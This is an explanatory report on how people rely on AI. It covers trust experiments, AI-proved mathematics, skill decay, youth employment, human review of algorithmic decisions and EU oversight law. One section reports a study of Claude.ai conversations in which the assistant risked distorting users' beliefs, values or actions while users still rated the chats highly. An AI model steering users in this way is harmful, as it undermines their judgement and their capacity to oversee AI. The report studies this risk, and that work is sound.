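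The questions were deliberately hard. Students who had tried them beforehand got 47% right, slightly worse than chance, so participants had little knowledge of their own to check the assistant against. The experiment is therefore a fair model of someone asking about an unfamiliar subject, but a poor model of an accountant asking about accounts. Participants' trust started high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. Outside the laboratory, such evidence often comes late or never. The library analyst, for example, might learn that her visitor figures were wrong only if a councillor happened to count the visitors.

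### Letting a chatbot settle personal questions

Many people ask chatbots about their marriages, their health or what they should do next, and these questions may not have a single right answer as a puzzle does. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for signs that a user might come away with a false picture of reality, adopt a value judgement that was not their own, or act against their own values. For example, a user might act against their values by sending a partner a message exactly as Claude wrote it, then regret that it didn't sound like them.

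Severe cases were rare. The automated classifier found a serious risk of distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, of distorted value judgements in one in 2,100, and of distorted actions in one in 6,000. Milder versions appeared in roughly one in 50 to one in 70. A chatbot with similar users and ten million conversations a day would have about 7,700 a day that carried a serious risk of distorted beliefs. These figures count conversations that carried a risk, whether or not anyone changed their mind, which a transcript can rarely prove.

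Users rated these conversations higher than average. Ratings fell below average where there were signs that users had acted on Claude's value judgements or scripts, but people who seemed to have acted on a false belief still rated the conversations well. This makes sense, since anyone who knew the belief was false would no longer hold it. Mitchell and colleagues take this as a sign that exchanges people find helpful can still weaken the independence they need to oversee AI. A company therefore can't rely on user satisfaction to detect the problem.

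### What mathematicians do now

Mathematicians face this question unusually directly because AI can now do the work they were best known for. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was proved using AI in November 2026. By then about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). The figure shows how common the tools are, but a disclosure could cover anything from tidying a paragraph to producing the whole proof.

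In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. The proxy worked well when people solved the problems, because they usually had to develop new ideas, which they could then teach to others. If a machine supplies the proof and nobody studies it, mathematicians learn that the result is true but may miss the ideas behind it.

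The geometer William Thurston had made a similar point in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), with an example that involved no machine. As a young man he proved theorems about foliations, a way of slicing a space into layers, so fast that others left the subject because they thought he was finishing it off. He later decided that he had given people answers when they wanted ways of thinking, and he put more effort into explaining his next big project.

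Reading is one job that people still have to do. A program such as Lean can establish that a proof is correct by checking every logical step, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means and work out why the proof succeeds. They can do this for a single important result. Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that experts had gone through and understood an AI system's proof of the conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. It is harder when OpenAI posts 722 manuscripts in one day, as it did in October. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error.

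People also choose the questions. In *New Math from OpenAI*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the model behind those manuscripts had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Each answer took almost no human effort, but an open problem exists because somebody thought it worth asking.

Mathematicians have always consumed results as well as produced them, and they routinely cite theorems whose proofs they haven't read. The human proof that classifies the finite simple groups (the building blocks of symmetry) runs to about 15,000 pages, but somebody had understood each part of it, and a puzzled reader could ask them. Mathematicians who read, choose and explain AI's proofs can keep this up only if enough of them have the training and time, and if universities reward the work. The evidence on whether mathematicians spend their days this way is still anecdotal.

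### Is directing a kind of making?

Mathematicians also disagree about who the author is. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of them have signed, reserves credit for humans, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author of its proofs. In other fields, people have long regarded architects and film directors as authors of their work rather than consumers of it, even though an architect lays no bricks and a director may never touch the camera.

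On this view, AI lets more people make things themselves. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analysed more than 800,000 messages from American ChatGPT users and found that 16.8% of the work-related messages concerned a task associated with another occupation, such as a salesperson exploring customer data that an analyst would once have handled. In Claude Code sessions that produced code, people outside software jobs reached verified success 29% of the time, compared with 34% for software workers. A lawyer who might never have had a tool for finding missing clauses in a folder of contracts can now build one with AI.

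This is a strong reply to the claim that AI only takes things away from people. It works less well for users who can't judge what the AI produces. The architect can read a structural drawing and send it back, but the salesperson may not know that the data counts some customers twice. A reasonable test of authorship is whether the person would have noticed and objected if the machine had produced something different in an important way. The lawyer probably passes this test for the clauses, which she knows well, but fails it for the code. She can make up for that by trying the tool on contracts she has already read.

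### Institutions that no longer need people

A person can pass that test every day and still lose influence over society. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments, companies and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human work. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need staff and customers. People can strike, leave or refuse an order, and those in charge have to allow for that possibility even when nobody acts on it.

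If AI systems did most of the work, people would keep their votes, but a government that drew its revenue from automated companies would have less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or content. Each step towards this could make sense for whoever took it, since a company that kept slower human staff would lose business to one that automated. The changes could also reinforce each other, for instance if companies used their profits from automation to lobby for rules that sped it up. All this could happen without any AI system rebelling or seizing anything. Kulveit and colleagues think people's loss of influence could become permanent, and count that as an existential catastrophe.

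They compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which need little tax from their citizens and are often less responsive to them. But Norway became rich from oil and stayed a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions. Pensioners are another counterexample. They do little paid work, but governments court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in societies that still need everybody else's work, and that nobody has tried running a democracy in which hardly anyone's work is needed.

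The usage figures measure how individuals treat a machine's output, but they can't settle whether institutions have to care what individuals want, which is what the argument is about. A falling share of tax revenue from wages would be an early sign that governments were becoming less dependent on people's work. The argument also depends on whether governments would then start to ignore their voters, which is harder to measure.

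## Why would employers and workers let useful skills run down?

Employers may need some human skills only when a machine fails, long before they stop needing people's work altogether. Keeping workers ready for those failures costs money even while the machine works. Economists treat this spending as an investment decision, which helps show when an employer can sensibly let a skill fade and when doing so leaves other people worse off.

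### What a fallback is worth

Suppose an insurer has an AI system that assesses claims better than its human assessors do. If it lets one assessor keep handling some claims herself, it loses 10 units of output this year, because she is slower than the system and makes more mistakes. In return, she stays in practice. If the system fails next year, she will be worth 40 units more than if she had spent this year approving its decisions. On average, the insurer gains if:

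chance of failure × 40 > 10

So keeping her engaged pays only if the chance of failure is above 25%. If a failure that nobody can handle costs ten times as much, her skill is worth 400 units when the insurer needs it, and the threshold falls to 2.5%. But if there is an even chance that she takes another job before the insurer needs her skill, the insurer can expect only half the benefit, and both thresholds double.

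| Value of her skill in a failure | She is certain to stay | She has an even chance of leaving |
|---|---:|---:|
| 40 units | 25% | 50% |
| 400 units | 2.5% | 5% |

If a system fails in one year out of 50, its failure rate is below every threshold in the table, so the insurer would let her skill fade even if it knew exactly what it was losing.

An employer probably doesn't know how likely a failure is, because failures are too rare to estimate it from experience. Even if the chance is 10% a year, four times the 2.5% threshold, there is a 59% chance of going five years without one. After those years, a manager could easily conclude that the practice had been a waste.

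The thresholds for a worker who may leave also reflect only the insurer's interest. If she moves to a competitor with a similar system, the competitor benefits from her skill. At a 40% chance of failure, her practice costs 10 units and is worth 16 on average to the two firms together, but the insurer can expect only 8, so it skips the practice.

### When workers can change jobs

In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) model this trade-off mathematically over two periods. In each period, a firm chooses how much of a task to route through a worker who is worse at it than the AI system. What the worker does in the first period determines how skilled they are in the second.

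The model separates the AI system's capability (how good its output is when it works) from its reliability (how often it works). When the system works, involving the worker lowers output. For example, if the system completes 90% of tasks correctly and the worker completes 50%, weighting the two equally gives 70%. When the system fails, the firm gets only the 50% that the worker can do alone.

Workers in the model learn by being involved and lose skill when the AI system does the work. They learn most when the system usually works but sometimes fails, because they see good output and also get practice without it. Skill is therefore harder to maintain as the system improves. At the rates Singh and colleagues use for one chart, a worker whose system fails 45% of the time keeps a steady level of skill if 57% of the work passes through them. If the system fails only 5% of the time, 92% of the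 work must pass through them.

If workers can't leave, the firm invests in their skills only so that they can take over when the AI system is off. It concentrates on the least skilled workers, who have the most room to improve and whose wages rise least as they do, and stops once they are good enough to take over. The firm invests less if the system will be more reliable in the second period, because it will need workers to take over less often. How capable the system will be in that period doesn't affect the investment, since workers' skills matter only when the system is off.

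If workers can choose between two firms that pay the same wage, they prefer the one where they will learn more. Attracting workers then gives each firm a second reason to keep people involved. This reason is strongest for workers who are nearly as good as the AI system, because involving them reduces output only slightly and extra skill raises their future wages most. So competition for workers can shift investment from the least skilled to the most skilled. Under this competition, greater capability increases investment, while greater reliability can increase or reduce it.

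If workers give little thought to what a job will teach them, competition to hire them leads firms to invest less in training than they would if nobody could leave. This is consistent with an argument the economist Gary Becker made in 1962. An employer has little reason to pay for skills that are equally useful elsewhere, because a trained worker can demand a higher wage or leave. Becker expected workers to pay for such training themselves by accepting lower wages while they learned.

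Identical firms can make different choices about training. In an example with two firms, only one trains its workers, but both can hire the trained workers in the second period. The firm that doesn't train earns 7.73 per worker, and the firm that does earns 7.47. A firm can profit this way as long as others keep training. If no firm trains, nobody replaces the experts who retire.

The size of these effects is much less certain than their direction. In the free-riding example, the AI system fails 72% of the time in the first period and 48% in the second, far more often than most firms would tolerate. The model also assumes that the least skilled workers lose the most skill through disuse and that anyone as good as the AI system loses none, whereas in the decay model described earlier, the most skilled person has the most skill to lose. If that is closer to the truth, firms might have reason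 to protect their experts even when nobody can leave.

Employers seem to be aware of the problem. Singh and colleagues cite a survey in which about half of business leaders said they already saw deskilling, though this is only their impression. They also describe a model by Caosun and Aral in which a decision-maker foresees the long-run loss of skill and still chooses to rely on AI, because the earlier gains outweigh the loss.

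### Who learns from whom

Becker's solution requires beginners to pay for their training, and many can't. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) examines what happens when machines take over the work that beginners used to offer in return for training. It focuses on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people can't fully write down, such as a lawyer's sense of which argument will persuade a judge.

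In Ide's model, people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. A novice works for one expert and reaches that expert's level of skill. The best experts take on several novices each, so the best methods spread and the economy grows.

When machines take over some of the novices' tasks, output rises at once. But the best experts then need fewer novices, and the rest go to work for weaker experts, learn less, and later have less to pass on. As a result, growth slows even though every novice still has a job.

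A novice would gladly pay to work under the best expert, but has no savings. A bank won't lend the money, because it can't seize a skill if the novice fails to repay. The wage can't fall below zero, so the novice can offer only labour. The expert therefore has no financial reason to consider what the novice would have gained later, and automates too much.

Ide works through an example in which machines are twice as productive as novices and take over about 30% of their remaining tasks. His formula gives the following results, with periods of about ten years:

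| Periods after automation | Output compared with no automation |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 68% higher |
| 1 | 41% higher |
| 2 | 19% higher |
| 3 | About the same |
| 4 | 16% lower |

Output grows by about 10% a period with the extra automation, compared with 30% without it. Whether people are worse off overall depends on how much weight they give to later generations.

The result reverses if automation lets the best experts run many more projects, because they may then take on more novices in total. In the model, technology that creates new tasks for novices also speeds up growth. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, but acknowledges that researchers haven't yet tracked where displaced juniors go.

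The model also assumes that people can learn tacit skills only from a human expert they work with. But the customer-service agents studied by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond learned from software trained on the company's best staff. If AI can spread good practice this way in other jobs, working beside the best expert matters less. However, answering customers may be easier to learn from examples than running a trial or a company.

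### When nobody adds to what everyone knows

Workers can also neglect a skill for their own reasons. Someone deciding how to invest their savings needs general knowledge about shares and bonds, and specific knowledge about their own plans and tolerance for risk. People usually acquire both by studying the subject. They keep the benefit of the specific knowledge, but much of the general knowledge they produce helps other people.

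*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) builds a model on this difference. An AI agent that recommends investments for a particular person saves them the effort of studying. They make a better decision today and are right to accept the help, but because they study less, they add less to the general knowledge that everyone uses. With less general knowledge, studying becomes less useful, so people do even less of it.

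This can end in what Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse, in which general knowledge eventually disappears. It happens if the AI is accurate enough and people cut back sharply on learning in response. Below a certain level of accuracy, a community can keep its general knowledge only if it starts with plenty. Above that level, every community eventually loses it. Specific advice is then worth little, because nobody has the general knowledge needed to use it.

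Moderately accurate AI can therefore leave people better off than very accurate AI. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the MIT centre that published the model, describes the resulting policy, in which governments would first suspend AI agents until general knowledge had recovered, then permanently limit the agents' accuracy.

Limiting AI's accuracy would be a drastic policy, and the model behind it depends most on how sharply people reduce their learning effort when AI improves. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured this. It also considers the policy politically unworkable, because a limit would make medical advice worse for today's patients to protect knowledge for later ones, and a country that imposed one would have trouble keeping out better systems from abroad.

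Another objection is to the assumption that only people produce general knowledge, since AI systems have now proved major theorems. Acemoglu and colleagues do consider AI that produces knowledge without human effort. In that case, knowledge can still collapse unless the AI is a perfect substitute for human learning, but it falls to some positive level rather than to zero. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that generations in the model don't overlap, and argues that including older people alongside younger ones would change its conclusions about stability.

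The best-known evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers publicly answer each other's questions. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25% decline in knowledge sharing there. This fits the model, since an engineer who gets a private answer from a chatbot leaves nothing for the next person to find. But a count of posts doesn't show how much knowledge the site lost, because many of the missing questions may have been routine.

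Both sides favour better ways of collecting and sharing what people learn. In the model, this always makes people better off and makes collapse less likely, and it doesn't require making AI worse.

### Entry-level jobs since 2022

The most detailed American evidence on beginners' jobs comes from ADP, a payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used its records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young workers elsewhere. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

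Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Employment declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they use it mainly to support their own work. Overall employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI still grew by about 4%.

The European Central Bank (2026) points out that young people usually suffer most when hiring slows. That explains why they do worse than older workers, but not why young people in jobs exposed to AI do worse than others their age. Higher interest rates might explain part of this gap, but it kept widening long after rates peaked. It also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for interest rates or remote work, or leave out technology firms.

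Other results give more reason for doubt. The gap shrinks after accounting for the education each occupation requires. Some differences between exposed and other occupations began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and don't claim that AI caused the gap.

European studies point in different directions:

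- In Germany, full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in the most exposed occupations fell by 14%, from about 279,000 to 239,000, while total employment there rose by 1.8%. According to Dow Jones Newswires' *Ifo*, the research institute behind these figures wants to examine other possible causes, including an ageing population and longer education.
- In France, permanent hires of young people fell more in exposed occupations, but firms that used AI heavily did not differ clearly from others in total employment, as Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI*.
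- Across the European Union, the agency Eurofound found no disproportionate effect on people aged 15 to 29, according to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026). Hiring slowed by a similar proportion for workers aged 30 to 49.

The age ranges may explain some of the disagreement. A fall among 22-year-olds in their first office job could easily be missed in an average for everyone aged 15 to 29.

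Canadian figures fit less well with a large effect of AI. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs that AI could more easily replace. Hiring for jobs that involve a lot of coding did fall, but firms had hired unusually many people for them during the pandemic. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, also mentioned American tariffs and changes in immigration.

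The decline may also affect experienced workers. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) describes a French indicator showing that vacancies grew more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI than in others in the same sector. The gap was about as large for jobs requiring more than four years' experience as for those requiring less than one. If AI is responsible, it is weakening demand for both experienced and junior workers.

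The American gap is large and persistent, but how much of it is due to AI is still unknown. None of these studies measured what young workers learn. Fewer entry-level jobs would mean fewer people in training, but a firm could also keep hiring juniors and give them nothing useful to practise.

### When expertise gains or loses value

People's willingness to learn also depends on what the skill will earn them. Autor and Thompson argue that wages depend on whether a machine takes over the simple or the expert part of a job. This helps to explain why automation can encourage learning in one occupation and discourage it in another.

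They compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks in the United States over several decades. Computers took over much of the accounting clerks' routine recording, so more of their remaining work required judgement. Fewer people could do that work, so wages rose and employment fell. For inventory clerks, computers took over more of the skilled work, such as keeping track of stock and prices, so more of the remaining work was handling goods. More people could do that, so wages fell and employment rose.

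A young accounting clerk had a good reason to study, while an inventory clerk had less reason to learn skills that computers now supplied. Neither wages nor employment alone shows whether an occupation is losing skill. For example, the number of inventory clerks might grow even as the most skilled clerks lose their advantage.

Recent German evidence looks more like the accounting clerks' case. Kiel Institute's *AI is transforming job profiles* (2026) reports that firms using AI intensively hire skilled workers more often, while simple office tasks decline. This benefits people who already have the skills, but if beginners learned by doing those simple tasks, it could also reduce the number of future experts. Higher wages should encourage people to train, though Ide's novices show why that may not be enough.

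### Steering AI towards helping workers

Some economists want to influence which kind of technology companies build. Erik Brynjolfsson, who also worked on the payroll study, made this case in his essay *The Turing Trap* (2022). The title refers to computer scientist Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its conversation from a person's. Brynjolfsson worries that trying to make machines imitate people leads developers to build machines that replace people.

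Brynjolfsson asks readers to imagine that an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time. The Greeks would have had pottery and clothing without working, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the later improvement in living standards came from doing things nobody could do before. He concludes that machines that extend human abilities usually have more to offer than machines that copy them.

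The trap is political as well as economic. Workers can bargain for a share of what a machine produces only if they are needed to operate it. As more people lose that bargaining power, they also lose the political influence they would need to reverse the trend. Brynjolfsson doesn't oppose all automation, but he thinks developers, managers and governments have too many reasons to favour it. American tax law, for example, generally treats income from capital more favourably than wages. He proposes removing such advantages and encouraging research into tools that help people do more.

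Critics of steering reply that replacing labour can also benefit workers. If a machine makes something more cheaply, customers pay less and have money left for other things, which somebody has to produce. People may even do more of the original work if demand for it grows enough. Suppose AI cuts the human time needed for a legal contract from ten hours to five. Lawyers' total hours fall by a quarter if lower prices lead customers to order 50% more contracts, but rise by half if customers order three times as many.

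History gives this reply some support. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that people kept working and real wages rose through earlier waves of technology. Ide cites an estimate that 60% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles introduced since 1940. But this evidence covers the whole workforce over decades, and a 50-year-old translator may never find work that pays as well. New jobs elsewhere also don't preserve the old skill for use when a machine fails.

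Steering is also difficult because the same tool can help one person and replace another. A program that drafts contracts lets a senior lawyer serve more clients, but may take away work a junior would have learned from. Officials who wanted to subsidise only helpful tools would have to decide whose work counted. They could avoid that choice by taxing labour and capital more equally. Employers would still decide which tasks to automate, but would no longer save tax by replacing a person.

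## Does keeping a person in the loop improve decisions?

Employers that automate a decision often keep a person in the loop, who must accept or overrule the machine's recommendation before it takes effect. Some laws require this. Accepting a recommendation doesn't change the decision, so reviewers improve accuracy only if they are right more often than the machine in the cases where they overrule it.

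### The arithmetic of overruling

Suppose an AI system is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a reviewer overrules it in 12:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviewer accepts | 82 | 6 | 88 |
| Reviewer overrules | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Even if she replaces all four wrong answers with correct ones, she also replaces eight right answers with wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. She caught four of the AI's ten errors, and a third of the cases she picked out were errors, compared with a tenth of all cases. So she can tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but not well enough to justify overruling the AI.

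On a yes-or-no question, overruling an AI system improves decisions only if the system is wrong in more than half of the cases the reviewer overrules. If the system is right 90% of the time, errors must be more than five times as common in those cases as they are overall. If it improves to 99%, they must be more than 50 times as common. As the system improves, a reviewer who made decisions better last year can therefore make them worse this year, even if she is as skilled as before. If her skill also fades, this will happen sooner.

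A reviewer can improve decisions even if she is less accurate than the machine overall. Someone who would get only 70 of the 100 cases right alone could still raise accuracy from 90% to 93% by overruling the machine in three cases and being right each time. A reviewer can also be worthwhile when she lowers accuracy, because some errors do more harm than others. If a missed error does three times as much harm as a needless reversal, the reviewer in the table prevents 12 units of harm and causes 8.

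In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied US judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. The judges overruled it for 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and 54% of those it recommended detaining, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. The judges had information that the algorithm did not use, such as details of the current charges and the defendant's mental health.

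Even so, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most did no better than overruling it at random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. These figures are estimates, since nobody finds out what a detained defendant would have done if released. They suggest that extra information is not enough to improve decisions, because most judges had it and still did worse than the algorithm. But banning overrides would also have stopped the judges who improved decisions.

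### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looks beyond bail decisions, pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

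The second comparison is demanding. Picking the better of two scores afterwards favours whichever was raised by luck, and an employer may not know in advance whether the person or the AI will do better. Still, it is the right comparison for an employer who could use either alone.

The effect depended on the type of task. When people had to choose from a fixed set of options, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27 standard deviations. When they created something, such as a text or an image, it did better by 0.19. That gain could be due to chance, because it is based on only 34 results, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes routine parts that AI can fill in around a person's idea. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole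 decision, and the person then had the final say.

Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered even more. The combination gained 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, and lost 0.54 when the AI was better. In one experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI alone with 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves, so they overrule the AI in the right cases.

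Few of these experiments involved generative AI, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI only, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, and the pattern was the same. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52) than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

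The loss may not have grown since 2024. Only 171 of the new results, from 54 experiments, included the AI working alone, and the loss shrinks to 0.20 without eight unusual experiments. The agents may also have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only samples of 30 at each stage. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the AI models in it are probably out of date.

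Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, looked more closely at why combining human and AI answers gains so little. They gave difficult questions to people recruited online and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. On the 952 questions in the main test, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. Choosing between the two answers based on confidence raised accuracy to 69.3%.

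People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even choosing perfectly between their answers would have brought accuracy to just under 78%. The rule achieved almost none of that gain because the model's confidence was about the same whether it was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues then took the questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, with explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%, but mainly because they adopted its correct answers. They showed no significant improvement on the questions the model got wrong, which are the ones a human reviewer is meant to catch.

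Many of the questions required specialist knowledge that the participants probably lacked. Doctors judging medical cases should do better. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

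*From Tool to Teammate* reports a later trial in which 70 clinicians and an AI system each assessed a case, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not statistically significantly different from the assisted clinicians' scores. The trial therefore shows that the AI improved clinicians' scores, but not that adding a clinician improved on the AI alone.

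Human-AI teams generally did better than people or AI alone in quiz tournaments that Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organised for *AI, Take the Wheel*. The tournaments paired 23 experienced players with AI teammates. On some questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems, and then gave their final answer. They missed a correct suggestion (3.9%) more often than they gave up a right answer for a wrong one (1.7%). The question writers had deliberately drawn on the different strengths of people and AI, so the result shows that such teams can work, but not how often they will. The AI systems also used models that are now old, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

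When somebody doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court may rule against them in a default judgment if the case meets certain requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), the AI alone did better than unassisted people on every requirement. People and AI together generally did better than either alone, and the reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes. The earlier pattern suggested that people would worsen the AI's results. One possible reason they didn't is that a specific legal requirement is easier to check than a general prediction about a person.

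*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation for these mixed results. A person who weighed all the evidence perfectly would never do worse with AI than the person or the AI would alone, and would do better than both unless the AI already had all of the person's evidence. But people may count the same evidence twice. A doctor who sees a faint shadow on a scan may feel much surer once the AI flags it, although both judgments are based on the same shadow. The benefit therefore depends on how accurate the AI is, how much evidence the person has that the AI lacks, and whether the person gives that evidence the right weight.

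The 2024 pattern still holds on average, with exceptions. But almost all of this evidence comes from short experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that their estimates don't cover long-term effects, such as whether people keep their skills. A reviewer who has approved an AI system's decisions for ten years may be worse at finding its errors than the people in these studies.

### What European law requires

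The European Union's AI Act nevertheless relies on human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a place at a school. The amended rule appears on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

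- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for instance from their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though national or EU law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

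As of December 2026, none of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start taking effect on 2 August 2026, but a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them six days before that date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), as the law is formally called, gives delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities as reasons for the change. The new dates are:

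| Type of high-risk system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as employment, education and law enforcement | From 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market or in use by the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
| Systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

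*EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), by the law firm White & Case, points out that the delay covers only this chapter of the Act, so other duties, such as those on transparency, can apply sooner.

Article 14 requires conditions that make good oversight possible, but it does not require anyone to test whether the reviewer's decisions are better than the machine's. The reviewer in the first example could have every power on the list and still lower accuracy by four points. Being aware of automation bias may not help much either, since instructions did not prevent it in the experiments described earlier.

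Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has, with some exceptions, barred organisations from using automation alone to make decisions that seriously affect a person. Because the rule covers only fully automated decisions, organisations have a reason to add a human reviewer even if the reviewer doesn't improve the decisions.

### Oversight as cover

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. In Green's account, the policies then do harm in two ways. Governments can more easily adopt a flawed algorithm, because officials can promise that a person will catch its mistakes. When a mistake does get through, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame that person.

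One of Green's cases shows how oversight can make an algorithm acceptable. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, partly because they remained free to disagree with it. That reasoning depends on judges being able to tell when the score is wrong. In another case, Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after face recognition software matched him to a theft, and the police chief blamed poor detective work. The detectives probably deserved some of the blame, but the department had chosen the software and decided how its officers would use it. Blaming the detectives draws attention away from those choices.

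Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. It could go ahead only if its case was approved through a democratic public review. The proposal would not rule out human reviewers. An agency could cite the evidence on default judgments in their favour, while the bail results would count against giving every judge the same freedom to overrule the algorithm.

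The proposal has drawbacks. An agency might spend a year gathering evidence while its unaided officials kept making more mistakes than the algorithm would. Laboratory results may also be a poor guide to how its own staff would perform, so the agency might have to run a trial before getting approval for wider use.

### Why keep a person anyway?

People often defend human involvement for reasons other than better decisions on average, such as accountability. A citizen can demand an explanation from an official, and a court or a minister can discipline or replace one, whereas an algorithm can't be held responsible. But accountability requires somebody with real control over the outcome, who may not be the person approving individual cases. If a benefits office gives a clerk 30 seconds per claim, it makes more sense to hold the manager who set that limit responsible than the clerk.

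Another reason to keep a person in the loop is that people need somewhere to appeal. Someone who is refused a benefit may know that the system has confused her with another claimant, and she needs a person who can listen and change the decision. Appeals can also improve accuracy, because people whose cases were wrongly decided have more reason to complain. Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 claims and gets 900 right. A hundred people appeal, and the system was wrong about 60 of them. A reviewer who gets 70 of the 100 appeals right raises the total from 900 to 930. If she had decided all 1,000 claims with the same 70% accuracy, only 700 would have been right. Appeals help only if people know they can appeal and have the time to do it, and those who don't may be the ones who most need the benefit.

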